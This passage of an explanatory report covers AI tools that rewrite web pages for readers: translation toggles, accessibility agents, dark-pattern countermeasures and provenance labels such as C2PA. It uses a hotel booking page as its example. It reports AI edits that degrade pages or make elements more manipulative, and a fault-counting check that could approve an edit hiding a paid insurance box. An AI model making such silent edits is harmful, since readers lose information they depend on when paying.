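Beliefs are harder to deal with, because the reader may not connect them with the page. Someone who read "Free cancellation until 10 June" may have told a friend that the trip was flexible and turned down another hotel. When the full line returns, that person may not read it, having already read the shorter version. A toggle should therefore mark the words it restores. Like the change summary, it should also appear before the reader pays.

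### Toggles in current products

The most familiar toggle is in browser translation. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Translations*, the reader clicks the translation icon in the toolbar and selects "Show original", which applies to the whole page. The instructions contain no warning about a reload. The reader can also set Firefox to always translate a language, or to never translate a particular language or site. With automatic translation on, the reader sees the translated page first and has to request the original.

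Firefox can also translate a selected sentence and show the result in a pop-up, leaving the page unchanged. The reader sees both versions together and has nothing to revert. This suits someone checking a single term but would be tiresome for a whole article.

Chrome can translate a page or a selection and keeps a list of languages to translate automatically, according to Google's *Translate pages and change Chrome languages*. The how-to site Geek Rewind explains that clicking the translation icon again offers the original page. The commenter with the Swedish forms reported that Chrome 131 and Safari 18, both from 2024, restored the original text without reloading the page.

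Apple's Writing Tools work on text that a person is writing, but they have finer controls than the browsers do. According to Apple's instructions for the iPad, Proofread underlines each change with a glowing line, and the writer can step through the changes and read an explanation of each. "Use Original" discards one change, "Original" switches between the two versions, and "Revert" restores the unedited text. The instructions don't describe a way to restore the original text after the writer taps "Done" to finish. Writing Tools can also summarise text on a web page, but Apple doesn't offer to replace the original with the summary, because the reader can't edit the page.

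Apple is moving some users to a newer feature called Write with Siri. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* still documents the older tools, but directs people who have the new Siri AI to the newer feature. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) describes a test version from June in which Siri made the changes first, then opened a panel showing the text before and after, with quick undo buttons.

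In Carbon, the set of interface parts and rules that IBM's designers use, "revert" means restoring the AI's text, the opposite of returning to the original. Under IBM's *AI label* guidance, updated in November 2026, a "revert" button replaces the label marking AI content when a user types over the AI's suggestion in a field. *Carbon for AI* calls it a "revert to AI" button, which is clearer, but the icon-only version doesn't display those words.

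| Control | How much it covers | What it brings back | Which version comes first | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, "Show original" | Whole page | The site's page | The site's, unless automatic translation is on | This visit, with separate settings for languages and sites |
| Chrome, translation icon | Whole page | The site's page | The site's, unless the language is on the automatic list | This visit, with separate lists of languages |
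| Apple Writing Tools, "Revert" | The text that the writer selected | The writer's text | The AI's, once the writer has asked for it | Until the writer taps "Done" |
| IBM Carbon, "revert to AI" | One field or other component | The AI's suggestion | The AI's | While the user's own version is in place |

IBM's choice makes sense in a business form, where the AI's suggestion came first and a user may want it back. On the hotel page, a button labelled "Show the hotel's version" would be clearer than "Revert", because the hotel, the extension and the reader may all have contributed to what is on the screen.

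A booking also runs over several pages. If the toggle covers only one page, someone who switches to the original on the room page could get shortened terms again at the payment step. The toggle should apply to the whole site until the booking is finished, with smaller controls for single edits such as the insurance box.

### An accessibility agent with one-step undo

Wanscher and colleagues also counted how often their extension's edits made a page worse. The extension collects the page's style rules and keeps the ones likely to affect most of the page, up to the model's limit of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The model then writes extra rules meant to improve 18 features of the page, such as contrast, text size and button size. It runs on the reader's own computer, so no company receives a record of the pages. The extension saves the resulting style sheet for each address and reapplies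 it on the next visit, and the reader can turn this off or clear the saved sheets.

The researchers tried six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 20 websites. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ten of the sites, including Booking.com and Ryanair, had obvious accessibility problems. The other ten, including Wikipedia and the British government's gov.uk, had good reputations. One evaluator counted the problems on each home page before and after the edit.

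One model produced no usable style rule in its 20 trials. Of the other five models' 100 trials, 24 left the page with fewer problems, 20 with more, and 56 with the same number. On the accessible sites, 14 trials improved the page and 14 made it worse. On the other sites, 10 improved it and 6 made it worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.454). The best edits removed two problems, and the worst added four to a page that had been in good shape.

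The models did best with text size and line spacing, which one broad rule can fix. They broke contrast about as often as they fixed it, because they were given only the style rules, not the page itself. A rule that darkens all text, for instance, helps with pale grey words on white but makes the label on a navy button unreadable. Such a rule can do more harm on sites that already have good contrast, which may be why those sites fared no better.

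These numbers are rough because the study had one evaluator, one attempt per model on each site and only ten sites in each group, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Nobody with a disability tried the pages, and larger models might do much better. Still, an agent that makes a page worse in a fifth of its trials needs an undo. This agent has a good one, but it only helps readers who notice the damage. A missing outline around the selected button is obvious to someone navigating by keyboard, but a mouse user might never notice it. The researchers kept a button for starting each edit by hand, and wrote that "silent autonomous modification would be irresponsible for now."

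Their remedy was to check each edit before keeping it. They built 42 test pages, 30 with deliberate faults and 12 without, and a program that looks for seven kinds of fault on the page as the browser displays it. The program found all 57 of the planted faults and raised no false alarms on the clean pages. The repair loop then works as follows:

1. The program counts the faults on the page.
2. A generator proposes a style sheet, and the loop applies it.
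3. The program counts again.
4. The loop keeps the sheet only if the total has fallen and no new kind of fault has appeared. Otherwise it removes the sheet and tries again, up to three times.

To test the loop, the researchers replaced the model with a stand-in that always proposed harmful rules. It made three attempts on each of 42 pages, and the loop rejected all 126 candidates. Every page ended byte-for-byte identical to its original. This is good evidence that removing an added sheet restores a page, at least on pages built for testing. When a second stand-in proposed known fixes, all 30 faulty pages were repaired.

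The result shows that the loop's rule works when the harm is a kind the program can count. No language model was used, so the result doesn't show how many of a real model's edits would pass, or whether those that passed would help anyone.

### If software checks the edits first

For some faults, software that rejects bad edits before they appear almost removes the need for a toggle. A program can calculate contrast more reliably than a reader can judge it, and a page that never loses contrast gives the reader one less reason to switch back.

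But automatic checks catch only what they measure, so the loop could approve the worst edit to the hotel page, which is hiding the insurance box. One check flags anything clickable that is smaller than 24 by 24 pixels, as many tick boxes are. If a style rule hid the box, the check would no longer flag it. The number of faults would probably fall, no new kind would appear, and the loop would keep the edit as an improvement while the £14 stayed in the order. Hiding small print could pass in the same way. Wanscher and colleagues didn't test edits like these, but they accept that harm outside the loop's checks can get through, and they recommend that people review a sample of the accepted edits.

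Comparing the charges in the form with those on the screen would catch the hidden box, but writing a check for every sentence whose meaning matters is much harder. Even in accessibility, where experts have refined the guidelines for decades, the main guidelines covered only about half the problems that blind users met, according to an earlier study by Power and colleagues that Wanscher and colleagues cite.

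An edit can also be unwelcome even if it has no faults. In 19 of the 100 trials, the agent visibly changed the page without affecting its score, and only a reader could judge whether those changes improved it. The person filling in Swedish forms had no complaint about most of the translations but still needed to see which word the government had used for "incorporation".

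## Experiments comparing silent removal, marking, explanation and switching

Designers need to know whether people want a change summary, a switch or a page that simply looks cleaner, and which of these helps them. The closest direct test is a set of three studies at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, which compared silent changes to a page with visible ones. The researchers imagined a tool that runs on the user's side and counters deceptive patterns in online shops. They made the altered pages themselves as mock-ups, without a generative model, and assumed that the tool found every pattern and never mistook an honest message for a trick. Those assumptions make the strongest case for silent changes, because the tool hides nothing that the reader needs.

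### Six ways to treat a manipulative message

The first study in *Investigating Visual Countermeasures Against Dark Patterns in User Interfaces* (Schäfer, Preuschoff and Borchers, 2023) was an online survey in which 40 people saw screenshots of a shop with one deceptive pattern at a time. The three patterns were a low-stock message; confirmshaming, which words the refusal of an offer so that the customer feels guilty or foolish for choosing it; and visual interference, which makes the shop's preferred option bigger and more colourful than the alternative.

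The imagined tool could change only how a pattern looked. It could not press buttons or make choices, so the user always had the final decision. Applied to the hotel's "Only 2 rooms left", its six treatments would look like this:

| Treatment | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| Explained highlight | The message in a red dotted box, with a warning sign that explains the trick when the reader points at it |
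| Plain highlight | The message in a red dotted box |
| Fading | The message in pale grey |
| Silent hiding | Nothing |
| Marked hiding | A green dotted box with no message in it |
| Switch | No message, but a glowing light bulb that brings it back when clicked |

For the other two patterns, hiding meant rewording a button or evening out the design.

Participants ranked the six treatments and the unchanged page for each pattern, and then overall. Overall, 19 of the 40 ranked the explained highlight first. The unchanged page did worst, with 14 people ranking it last. Participants disagreed about silent hiding, which 9 ranked first and 11 ranked last.

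The written comments explain the split. Eleven people liked that silent hiding countered the manipulation, and nine liked the clean page. But eleven feared the tool would remove something relevant, and ten objected that it gave no sign of its changes. One pointed out that the tool's makers "could use it to manipulate in other ways".

Participants rated marked hiding well below silent hiding on every scale and ranked it barely above the unchanged page, according to Preuschoff's 2023 master's thesis, *Designing Countermeasures Against Dark Patterns in User Interfaces*, which covers both this survey and the study that followed. The researchers had expected people to see marked hiding as an honest version of silent hiding. Twelve people thought it might be confusing to highlight something they couldn't see. Eight wanted to know why the tool had hidden it, and six wanted a way to see the original.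 One thought the empty box could make a harmless website feel unsafe.

This result suggests a risk in the shortest change summaries, such as a watermark or "3 changes on this page". Telling people that something has changed, with no way to find out what, can leave them more uneasy than either saying nothing or explaining the change. The most common complaint about the plain highlight was also that it gave no explanation.

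Opinions on the switch were milder. Eleven people liked being able to see the original, while five thought it would slow them down. One expected users to "click it all the time to double-check whether the program decided right". Another expected to use the switch often at first, then less as the tool proved reliable. The second prediction seems more likely for a tool that works well, and it means people would check the tool's decisions less as they came to trust it.

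The survey has obvious limits. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and Reddit, 32 of the 40 had a technical academic background, and most already knew about deceptive patterns. Participants didn't click on anything, so they had to imagine how each treatment would feel during a real purchase. This is hardest for the switch, because people use it by clicking.

### From screenshots to shopping

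The second study, *Fighting Malicious Designs* (Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2024), tested working prototypes of the explained highlight, silent hiding and the switch on 13 deceptive patterns in a laboratory. The figures below come from Preuschoff's thesis, which describes the experiment in detail.

The 20 participants were aged 21 to 31, and 19 had a background in science or technology. They shopped in two invented stores, ordering a smartphone for a 12-year-old cousin in one and a concert ticket in the other. Each person made four purchases, one with each treatment and one on an unchanged page.

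Before each purchase, the researchers explained the treatment and showed it on a practice page that sold muffins, next to a printout of the original. Shoppers in the "silent" condition therefore knew that the tool was hiding things, even though the page gave no sign of it. The study doesn't show how people behave when they don't know about the changes.

| | Unchanged | Explained highlight | Silent hiding | Switch |
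|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score | 59.5 | 42.5 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Trust in the shop (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.32 |
| Purchases that met the shopper's goal | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Share of choices when asked about each pattern | 5% | 40% | 35% | 20% |

The usability score comes from a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Silent hiding and the switch both scored well above the unchanged page, and the explained highlight scored well below it. Most of that drop came from the smartphone shop, where the explained highlight scored 34.3 and the unchanged page scored 66.5. In the ticket shop, their scores were nearly equal, at 50.8 and 52.5.

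In a direct comparison with ten people, the switch raised usability fairly consistently, by an average of 15.3 points with a standard deviation of 12.1. The explained highlight lowered it by an average of 10.5 points, but with a standard deviation of 26.1, so some people must have found the explanations much more of a nuisance than others did. With ten people, an average fall of that size could be chance.

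After the four purchases, participants ranked the versions. The explained highlight and the switch tied for the best average rank, and the explained highlight was ranked first most often. Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the explained highlight to silent hiding, and eight preferred even the unchanged page to silent hiding. Participants had therefore given their lowest usability scores to one of the two top-ranked versions, and their highest to a version that most of them ranked lower.

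These results can be consistent, because people can find a tool tiresome and still want it, as they do with seat-belt alarms. One participant accepted that the warnings made the website feel worse, but thought a site with so many tricks deserved it. Still, a company would choose silent hiding if it measured only ease of use, and a different option if it asked users to rank them.

### A tidier shop looks more honest

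Both shops were manipulative by design, so customers had good reason to distrust them. Participants did distrust them on the unchanged pages, with an average trust rating of 3.17 out of 7. When the tool silently hid the tricks, the rating rose to 4.6, although the sellers were just as manipulative as before. Only the explained highlight lowered trust, to 2.8.

The switch raised trust to 4.32, almost as much as silent hiding did, even though it placed a visible control beside each altered element. For the group as a whole, the clean appearance seems to have mattered more than the number of controls, from which shoppers could have concluded that the seller used a lot of tricks. One participant did use the controls to judge the site.

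More charitably, people may have rated the page as they were using it, with the tool's protection included. A rating of 4.6 would then be reasonable for a shop whose traps no longer work. But the tool disabled only some of the traps, and the customer was still about to pay the seller. Five participants themselves raised the risk that silent hiding could make a dubious page look more trustworthy than it was.

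Silent hiding and the switch both failed to deal with a warranty that the smartphone shop added to the basket automatically. The tool could change only how the page looked, so neither could remove the warranty, and both left it in the basket unmarked. The explained highlight drew attention to it.

Preuschoff counted mistakes only on each person's first visit to a shop, so each combination of shop and treatment had five people. With the switch, two of the five bought the warranty without noticing it. With silent hiding, one of the five noticed it but thought it was compulsory. All ten people who saw the unchanged page or the explained highlight got what they wanted.

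The three failures among 20 people are weak evidence that the cleaned-up page lowered people's guard, because all three would fall in the same half of the sample by chance about one time in five. The ticket shop also gave the opposite result. All ten people with silent hiding or the switch succeeded there, compared with three of the five who had explanations and two of the five with the unchanged page. One participant did raise the concern, writing that hiding tricks creates "a false sense of safety" in which users miss whatever the tool couldn't remove.

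Both failures with explanations involved a newsletter question worded to mislead. The tool had put a box around the question and offered an explanation, but two people still signed up. Shoppers also judged their own success poorly. In the ticket shop, people with explanations were fairly confident that they had reached their goal, though only 60% had. Everyone with silent hiding reached their goal, but they were less confident that they had.

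### Which treatment for which trick

The researchers also asked participants which treatment they would choose for each of the 13 patterns. Overall, 40% of choices went to the explained highlight, 35% to silent hiding and 20% to the switch. Three patterns that the tool could not hide raised the total for explanation: the warranty in the basket, a forced registration and a set of hidden costs. Participants clearly preferred explanation for these three, where the other treatments did nothing. If nearly everyone chose it there, silent hiding was the most common choice for the remaining ten.

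People's preferences depended on whether the element might contain something useful. Most chose silent hiding for messages about other customers' activity or the level of demand, because they saw no useful information in them. More people wanted an explanation or a switch for a countdown to the end of a sale, since the deadline might be real. Most wanted to keep some way of reading customer reviews of doubtful origin.

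Participants disagreed about a pre-selected expensive option, partly because hiding the selection would not undo it. The order would still include something the page no longer showed, as with the hidden insurance box that stays ticked. Some participants noticed this mismatch and disliked it.

On the hotel page, these preferences would favour hiding "Only 2 rooms left" with a way to bring it back, and explaining the insurance box in plain view. They don't show how to treat the shortened cancellation line, because every element in the Aachen studies was there to manipulate the customer, and the researchers told participants so. A customer who is happy to have a fake countdown removed has not thereby consented to losing the exception for prepaid rates.

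Preferences also varied between samples. In the third study, reported in *Investigating User Preference on Visual Countermeasures Against Deceptive Patterns*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) tested the same three treatments with 61 people online. These participants chose to hide a manipulation or leave it unchanged more often than the laboratory group did, and both choices produce a page without boxes or switches. This larger sample weakens the case for explanation as a default, but it still does not support the idea that one treatment suits everybody.

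### Wanting to be informed and wanting a clean page

Across the studies, people objected both to changes made without their knowledge and to pages crowded with notices about those changes. In the survey, 14 of the 40 participants complained that the explained highlight was too cluttered, and one compared the warning sign to a download button for a virus. Yet participants thought the explained highlight improved the feel of the website about as much as silent hiding, which adds nothing to the page.

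Those screenshots contained one pattern each. In the laboratory, where the shops contained several patterns, half of the 20 participants described the explained highlight as cluttered, overwhelming or confusing. They also rated it the least likely of the three treatments to make the page better. Two thought the boxes looked like part of the shop, and three worried that the boxes would draw attention to the messages they warned about. Marking every change in place would be far worse on a page that a generative model had restyled.

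Schäfer and colleagues suggest starting newcomers with explanations or a switch, then moving them to silent hiding once they recognise the tricks and trust the tool. This suits a tool that does the same thing every time, but it is riskier with a generative model, because twenty good edits on familiar sites are weak evidence of what the model will cut from an unfamiliar hotel's terms.

The laboratory participants most often suggested combining explanation with the switch. One described a clean page on which each switch brings back the original together with an explanation. Six people wanted a single switch for the whole page. Putting explanations behind a switch keeps the page uncluttered and the information one click away. However, the design would have to make an exception for anything that costs money, because the people who overlooked the warranty would not have clicked on a switch to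 find it.

In *Lumi*, Girnus (2025) tested combinations of this kind with an assistant shaped like a smiling light bulb. Participants bought a wall clock from a mock furniture shop. Depending on the version, the assistant marked the deceptive patterns, removed them, explained them in a chat window or did several of these. One version let people set the assistant's behaviour before they started. Participants favoured removal with optional information and liked having personal control. Versions that only provided information did poorly, which fits the 2025 survey better than the earlier rankings.

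Removal in Lumi also went further than in the earlier studies. The assistant left the warranty unticked, selected the cheaper shipping and kept unrequested batteries out of the basket. The order therefore matches the screen, which prevents the mismatch that let the smartphone warranty through. But the assistant also makes purchasing decisions this way, and a customer who wanted express delivery would have to notice that it had chosen standard.

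Before building the assistant Lumi, Girnus asked five people who already knew about deceptive patterns what they wanted from such a tool, and three of them voted on the ideas. The most popular idea was for the assistant to decline cookies, ideally without the banner appearing. A clear mark showing what the assistant had done was also popular. Three votes are too few to show what the public wants, but it is reasonable to want both. Somebody who always declines cookies doesn't need to be told about it on each page. A mark is more useful when the assistant has decided something that the person hasn't thought about yet.

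### Letting people choose each change

If people differ this much, a tool could ask each user which change they want. *From Awareness to Action* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents Dark Pita, a browser extension that tells users about deceptive patterns on sites they visit and lets them choose how to alter each one. The alteration stays on later visits. Fifteen people used the extension for two weeks in their everyday browsing, a much longer and more natural trial than a laboratory session.

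Seven of the 15 participants said that changing the interface made them feel empowered. One singled out being able to highlight posts that Twitter's algorithm had recommended, which adds information to the page without removing anything. Some also valued that an outside party had made the tool. Participants recognized, for example, that Facebook's option to hide an advertisement and give a reason also serves the company.

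The study had no comparison group, and feeling empowered does not show that participants made better decisions. The main weakness of lasting changes is that people forget they made them, and two weeks is too short to test for that.

Dark Pita worked with a selected sample of patterns, whereas a generative model can try to alter any element, including uncatalogued ones. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the HTML of deceptive elements and repeatedly asked it to make them less manipulative. After three rounds, 91% of the elements were less manipulative than the originals and 4% were more manipulative. The researchers had made most of the test material themselves, and they measured the rewritten elements, not how shoppers reacted to them. Still, the error rate means that a tool applying these edits silently would sometimes make a page more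 manipulative while its user believed it was doing the opposite.

Approval before the change is one defence against such errors. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *PAGEGUIDE*, built a Chrome extension that hides whatever the user describes, such as advertisements or posts about a particular company. It works in four steps:

1. The extension numbers the elements on the page and sends the list to a model, Gemini 3 Flash, with the user's request.
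2. The model returns the elements that match, each with a one-sentence reason and a snippet of its content.
3. A pop-up lists them with a tick beside each. The user can jump to any element on the page to inspect it, and untick those that should stay.
4. When the user presses "Confirm", the extension hides the rest with a style rule.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, 94 students tried the PageGuide extension in a laboratory, with at most three minutes for each task. They correctly identified 30% of the elements they were supposed to hide with ordinary browser tools and 56% with PageGuide. The median time for correctly completed tasks fell by about 70%, from 104 seconds to 31.7, although the paper's conclusion gives a saving of 50.8%. The latest version reports a different experiment, on verifying a model's answers.

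The improvement in accuracy is large and unlikely to be chance, and it shows the value of having a model search the page. The experiment can't show whether asking for approval helped, because no group used the same model with silent hiding. Some students found it cumbersome to review long lists. PageGuide doesn't save users' choices between sessions, so they would face the same list again on their next visit. Dark Pita users avoid this repeated review, but they may forget the changes.

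The students' reports suggest that many did not review the lists closely. After using PageGuide to hide things, 83% said they had completed the task, but average accuracy was only 56%. Without it, 28% said they had completed the task and average accuracy was 30%. The first figure is the share of people who thought they had finished and the second is the share of elements they got right, so they measure different things, but they differed widely only when the model did the searching. The pop-up may have encouraged this, because it lists only what the model found, with every item already ticked.

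## Provenance indicators: labels, signed records and the rules that require them

The researchers told participants in these experiments what kind of tool had altered the page, but someone who opens the hotel page at home doesn't have that information. A shortened cancellation line could come from the reader's own extension, a travel site or the hotel itself. A provenance indicator is a label, icon or signed record that gives the source of content and the changes made since.

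### Labels, metadata and signatures

People use "provenance" to mean visible labels, hidden metadata or signed records, and these differ greatly in how much readers can rely on them.

A visible label is text or an icon on the page, such as "Shortened with AI". It shows only that whoever controls the page chose to display it. For example, Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, has an add-on that displays AI labels. According to the documentation, Drupal's *AI Disclosure*, the add-on "records a decision and shows it" without checking whether the decision is right.

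Machine-readable metadata is information about a page that software reads but people normally don't see. For example, the code behind *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) includes a tag that marks the page as translated by AI, with no label required, and lists "AI modified" as the icon that would apply. Tags like this let a browser or search engine treat millions of pages in the same way. But anyone who can write the page can add a false tag.

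A signed record lets software check that the holder of a particular key signed it and that the content has not changed since. A valid signature therefore shows who vouched for the content, but not whether it is true. If the hotel signs a page with the line "Only 2 rooms left" while forty rooms are empty, the signature is still valid.

### How Content Credentials work

The leading standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that calls its records Content Credentials. The specification, C2PA (2026), uses the example of a camera that signs each photograph as it takes it. The hotel's publishing software could do much the same with the booking page:

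1. The software writes a set of statements about the page, called assertions. One might record that a model translated the page into English.
2. It runs the page through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different page with the same string. The software stores the string as another assertion. This "hard binding" ties the record to that exact page.
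3. It lists the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the name of its holder.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and attaches the manifest to the page.

To check the page, a browser computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It also checks the signature and whether the certificate's issuer is on the browser's list of trusted issuers. If the hashes don't match, the page has changed since the hotel signed it. The page may be intact even when the issuer isn't on the list, but there is then no good reason to believe the name on the record.

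That name may also be less informative than a reader expects. Version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, removed the fields that identified people and organisations as actors and introduced a default list of trusted certificates for hardware and software. A check against that list might show that a certain publishing program made the record, but not that anyone at the hotel had approved the cancellation terms. Browsers can add their own trust lists, which might allow them to recognise hotel chains or newspapers.

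The standard also covers later versions of a page. Suppose a travel site copies the hotel's page and has a model shorten the terms. If the travel site follows the standard, it keeps the hotel's manifest, records the hotel's page as an "ingredient" of the new page, lists its changes and signs a new manifest. A browser can then trace the new page back to the hotel.

However, the browser can compare only the newest hash with the page it has received. The older manifest describes a version that the reader may not have, so the chain can show that the hotel signed something earlier but can't restore the words "except for prepaid rates". The travel site also supplies the list of edits itself. Version 2.3 recommends that signers state whether their list is complete, so a valid record can have gaps. Because the standard is voluntary, the travel site could also discard the hotel's manifest and publish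 the page with no record at all.

C2PA partly addresses lost records by letting software look up a missing manifest in a database, using either a fingerprint computed from the content or an invisible watermark found in it. This suits photographs, which have millions of pixels, but a nine-word line about cancellation has very little room for a watermark.

### Signing text and web pages

C2PA added support for plain text to its standard in version 2.3, released in December 2025. Version 2.4 defines three ways to embed a manifest in text, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Plain text carries the manifest as invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting. Structured text, such as program code, carries it in a comment or a block at the top. A web page carries it in the HTML.

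*Crate c2pa_html*, the documentation of a programming library for signing web pages, describes two ways to attach a manifest to an HTML page. The publisher can put the whole manifest in a script element in the head of the page or add a link to a manifest stored elsewhere, which is the preferred option in the specification. The hash covers the stored bytes of the HTML file.

To sign a booking page this way, the hotel's server would have to sign every copy, because it builds the page afresh for each visitor's dates and prices. A hash of the HTML file also leaves out linked style sheets and scripts. If a script fetches the room count after the page loads, the signature doesn't cover "Only 2 rooms left".

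Products that check Content Credentials in 2026 mostly check them on media files. Hanna's *Introducing Credentio* (2026) counts nearly 40 Google products that conform to the standard. Google Messages lets people look up the editing history of photos, videos and audio files in their chats, according to The News International's *Google Messages adds AI-detection to every chat photo* (2026). In May, 9to5Google reported that Google's image search tools could answer questions about whether AI had made a photo, and that Chrome would get the same tools within weeks. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that Instagram also planned to support the standard. In October, the British government began a trial on some of its own content, which Government Communications describes in *Content Credentials*.

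No major browser seems to check a web page's wording in this way yet, so a reader may be able to find out whether the hotel's photograph of the pool is genuine, but not whether the cancellation terms are the hotel's own.

### Edits that the hash misses

Signing a page helps detect AI edits made before it reaches the reader, since any change should break the match with the publisher's hash. This works against the travel site, which sends the reader a different file from the one the hotel signed, but not in the same way against changes made in the reader's own browser.

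An extension edits the DOM, the browser's in-memory version of the page, and doesn't change the HTML file. A browser that checked the file on arrival would correctly report a valid signature from the hotel, even if an extension then changed the cancellation line on the screen to something the hotel never wrote.

Checking the live tree instead would not solve the problem. To compute a hash, the browser would first have to write the tree back out as HTML, and *Crate c2pa_html* warns that doing so invalidates the record by design. For example, the hotel's insurance box arrives as `<input type="checkbox" name="insurance" checked>`, but a browser writes it back out as `<input type="checkbox" name="insurance" checked="">`. The three extra characters make no difference to the reader, but they change the hash. The hotel's own script would also break the match when it lowered the room count from 3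 to 2.

A check of the file still passes after an extension has rewritten the page. Checking the live page instead doesn't solve this, because that check fails even when nobody has altered the page. To detect changes on the user's side, the browser has to track the edits themselves.

### Who could vouch for the altered page

The hotel can't sign the altered page because it has never seen that page. The company behind the model could sign the sentence its model returned, but may not know where the extension put it or what the extension removed to make room.

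The extension has more information, but a signing key inside it sits on the reader's computer, where a determined person can copy it. The extension's maker could keep the key on a server instead, but the extension would then have to send the server a copy or a hash of every page it changed, which would show the maker a good deal of what the reader does online.

That leaves the browser, which runs the extension and draws the page. A browser could record each change to the page's tree and which extension made it. It could then treat the hotel's page as an ingredient and sign a manifest for the new version, with a key held in the computer's secure hardware. Browsers would need new features to do this.

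Most readers would gain little from that signature, because they already have to trust the browser to draw the page correctly, and the browser could show them its record of the edits. A signature becomes useful when the page leaves the device. If a guest on a prepaid rate demands a refund and sends the hotel a saved copy of the page, a signed record would show both sides that the guest's extension removed the exception for prepaid rates.

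The same record could also expose people. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker anonymously sends journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing. The filmmaker's editing software supports C2PA and asked for a name and email address during installation, so the footage could identify its source. A signed history of page edits could reveal which sites a person visits, or that the person relies on an accessibility tool. Apart from any duties under data protection law, it would therefore be better for a browser to keep the history on the device and sign it only on request.

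The indicator should be in a part of the browser window that pages cannot draw on, such as the toolbar beside the address. Anything inside the page is easy to fake, because the hotel or a scammer can draw a "Verified original" badge there. The site's scripts and a browser extension can also delete each other's notices from the page.

A provenance indicator should also show a page's signature separately from any later changes, because "The hotel signed this file" and "Your extension has since made 3 changes" can both be true of the same page. A single green tick for the signature would lead the reader to trust words that the hotel did not write.

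### Marking AI use in HTML and headers

Some developers have proposed simpler marks with no signatures. Abaris (2026), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, suggests that servers declare AI use in an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends along with a page. The header has four possible values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `none` | Nobody used AI to create the content or make substantial changes to it |
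| `ai-modified` | People wrote most of the content and AI assisted or modified it |
| `ai-originated` | AI wrote the core of the content, and people then reviewed, edited or guided it |
| `machine-generated` | AI produced the content with little or no human review |

The header applies to the whole page and can't show which part AI changed. It also has no protection against tampering, so a server can send a false value and an intermediary can sometimes alter it. The draft warns against relying on the header for security decisions. A missing header doesn't show whether AI was used.

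Abaris's draft was due to expire on 3 August 2026 and never had the backing of a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes standards of this kind. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a more active draft there, sounds similar but is meant to let publishers state how AI companies may use their pages.

Weekly (2026) proposes an `ai-disclosure` attribute that authors can add to any element of a page. A news site could mark an article as `none` and the summary beside it as `ai-generated`. The other values are `ai-assisted` and `autonomous`, the latter for content that no person has reviewed. Weekly presents the attribute as a voluntary declaration that complements C2PA's cryptographic checks.

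Weekly and Abaris presented the idea in March to a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. According to the minutes, W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026), one participant thought `ai-disclosure="none"` could be read as a refusal to disclose. Another asked how to classify a memo that AI had written from a person's rough notes, and Weekly agreed that the line between "assisted" and "generated" was the fuzziest part of the proposal. The chair pointed out that many good formats for describing web pages had failed because nobody had a reason to use them. Weekly hoped that regulation, and perhaps better visibility for sites that disclose, would give people a reason to use this one.

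A separate W3C community group is now working on the syntax and held its first meeting in May. According to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, hosting the group does not mean the consortium endorses its work.

These proposals assume that the publisher knows AI was involved and wants to declare it. An extension that shortened the cancellation line could add Weekly's attribute to it, and a browser could then display a mark beside the line. As with inline marks, if the extension deleted the room warning, it would need to leave a stub to carry the attribute, and if it hid the insurance box, any mark on the box would be hidden too.

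### How much to put under one label

Abaris gives grammar checking and summaries as examples of `ai-modified` content. A hotel page where AI corrected a comma would get the same value as one where AI dropped an exception. Any label for a whole page has this weakness, and it gets worse as AI tools spread. Weekly told the W3C meeting that AI would assist with at least part of all web content within a few years. If that happens, every page will have a "some AI" label, and the label will no longer distinguish between pages.

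In 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures on Facebook and Instagram, relying partly on metadata that editing programs had added to the files. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after they had used an AI tool for minor retouching, such as removing a small blemish. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that had only been edited with AI, but kept it in plain view on pictures that AI had generated.

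The metadata was accurate, since the photographers had used AI tools. Meta mistakenly treated a record that a tool had been used as a statement about how the picture was made. The new wording is harder to object to but vaguer. Moving the label into a menu spares photographers a misleading mark, but it also makes a serious AI edit easier to miss.

Unfair labels matter because people tend to think less of work once they learn that AI was involved. Masnick raised this kind of objection in August 2026, after Anthropic began watermarking its models' text to comply with EU rules. Someone who uses a model because of a disability, or to correct the English in a letter, gets the same mark as someone who uses it to deceive.

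Apple's mark, by contrast, was too weak. Its iPhones used AI to shorten notifications, and in December 2024 one summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained. The text appeared beside the BBC's logo, and although a small symbol marked it as a summary, the BBC was the only organisation whose name a reader would notice.

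In January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, which prevented further false headlines, and put the remaining summaries in italics. Later that year it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that they could contain errors. Italics are a poor substitute for a label naming Apple, because readers have to learn what they mean, and even then they don't show that Apple's software wrote the sentence. The label "Summarised by Apple" would have addressed the BBC's complaint more directly.

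When a page tool changes wording, prices or controls, marking the individual elements is the better choice, because readers need to know which part to doubt. For instance, the label "Shortened by your extension" beside the cancellation line would identify both the change and the tool that made it.

### Detecting edits without a record

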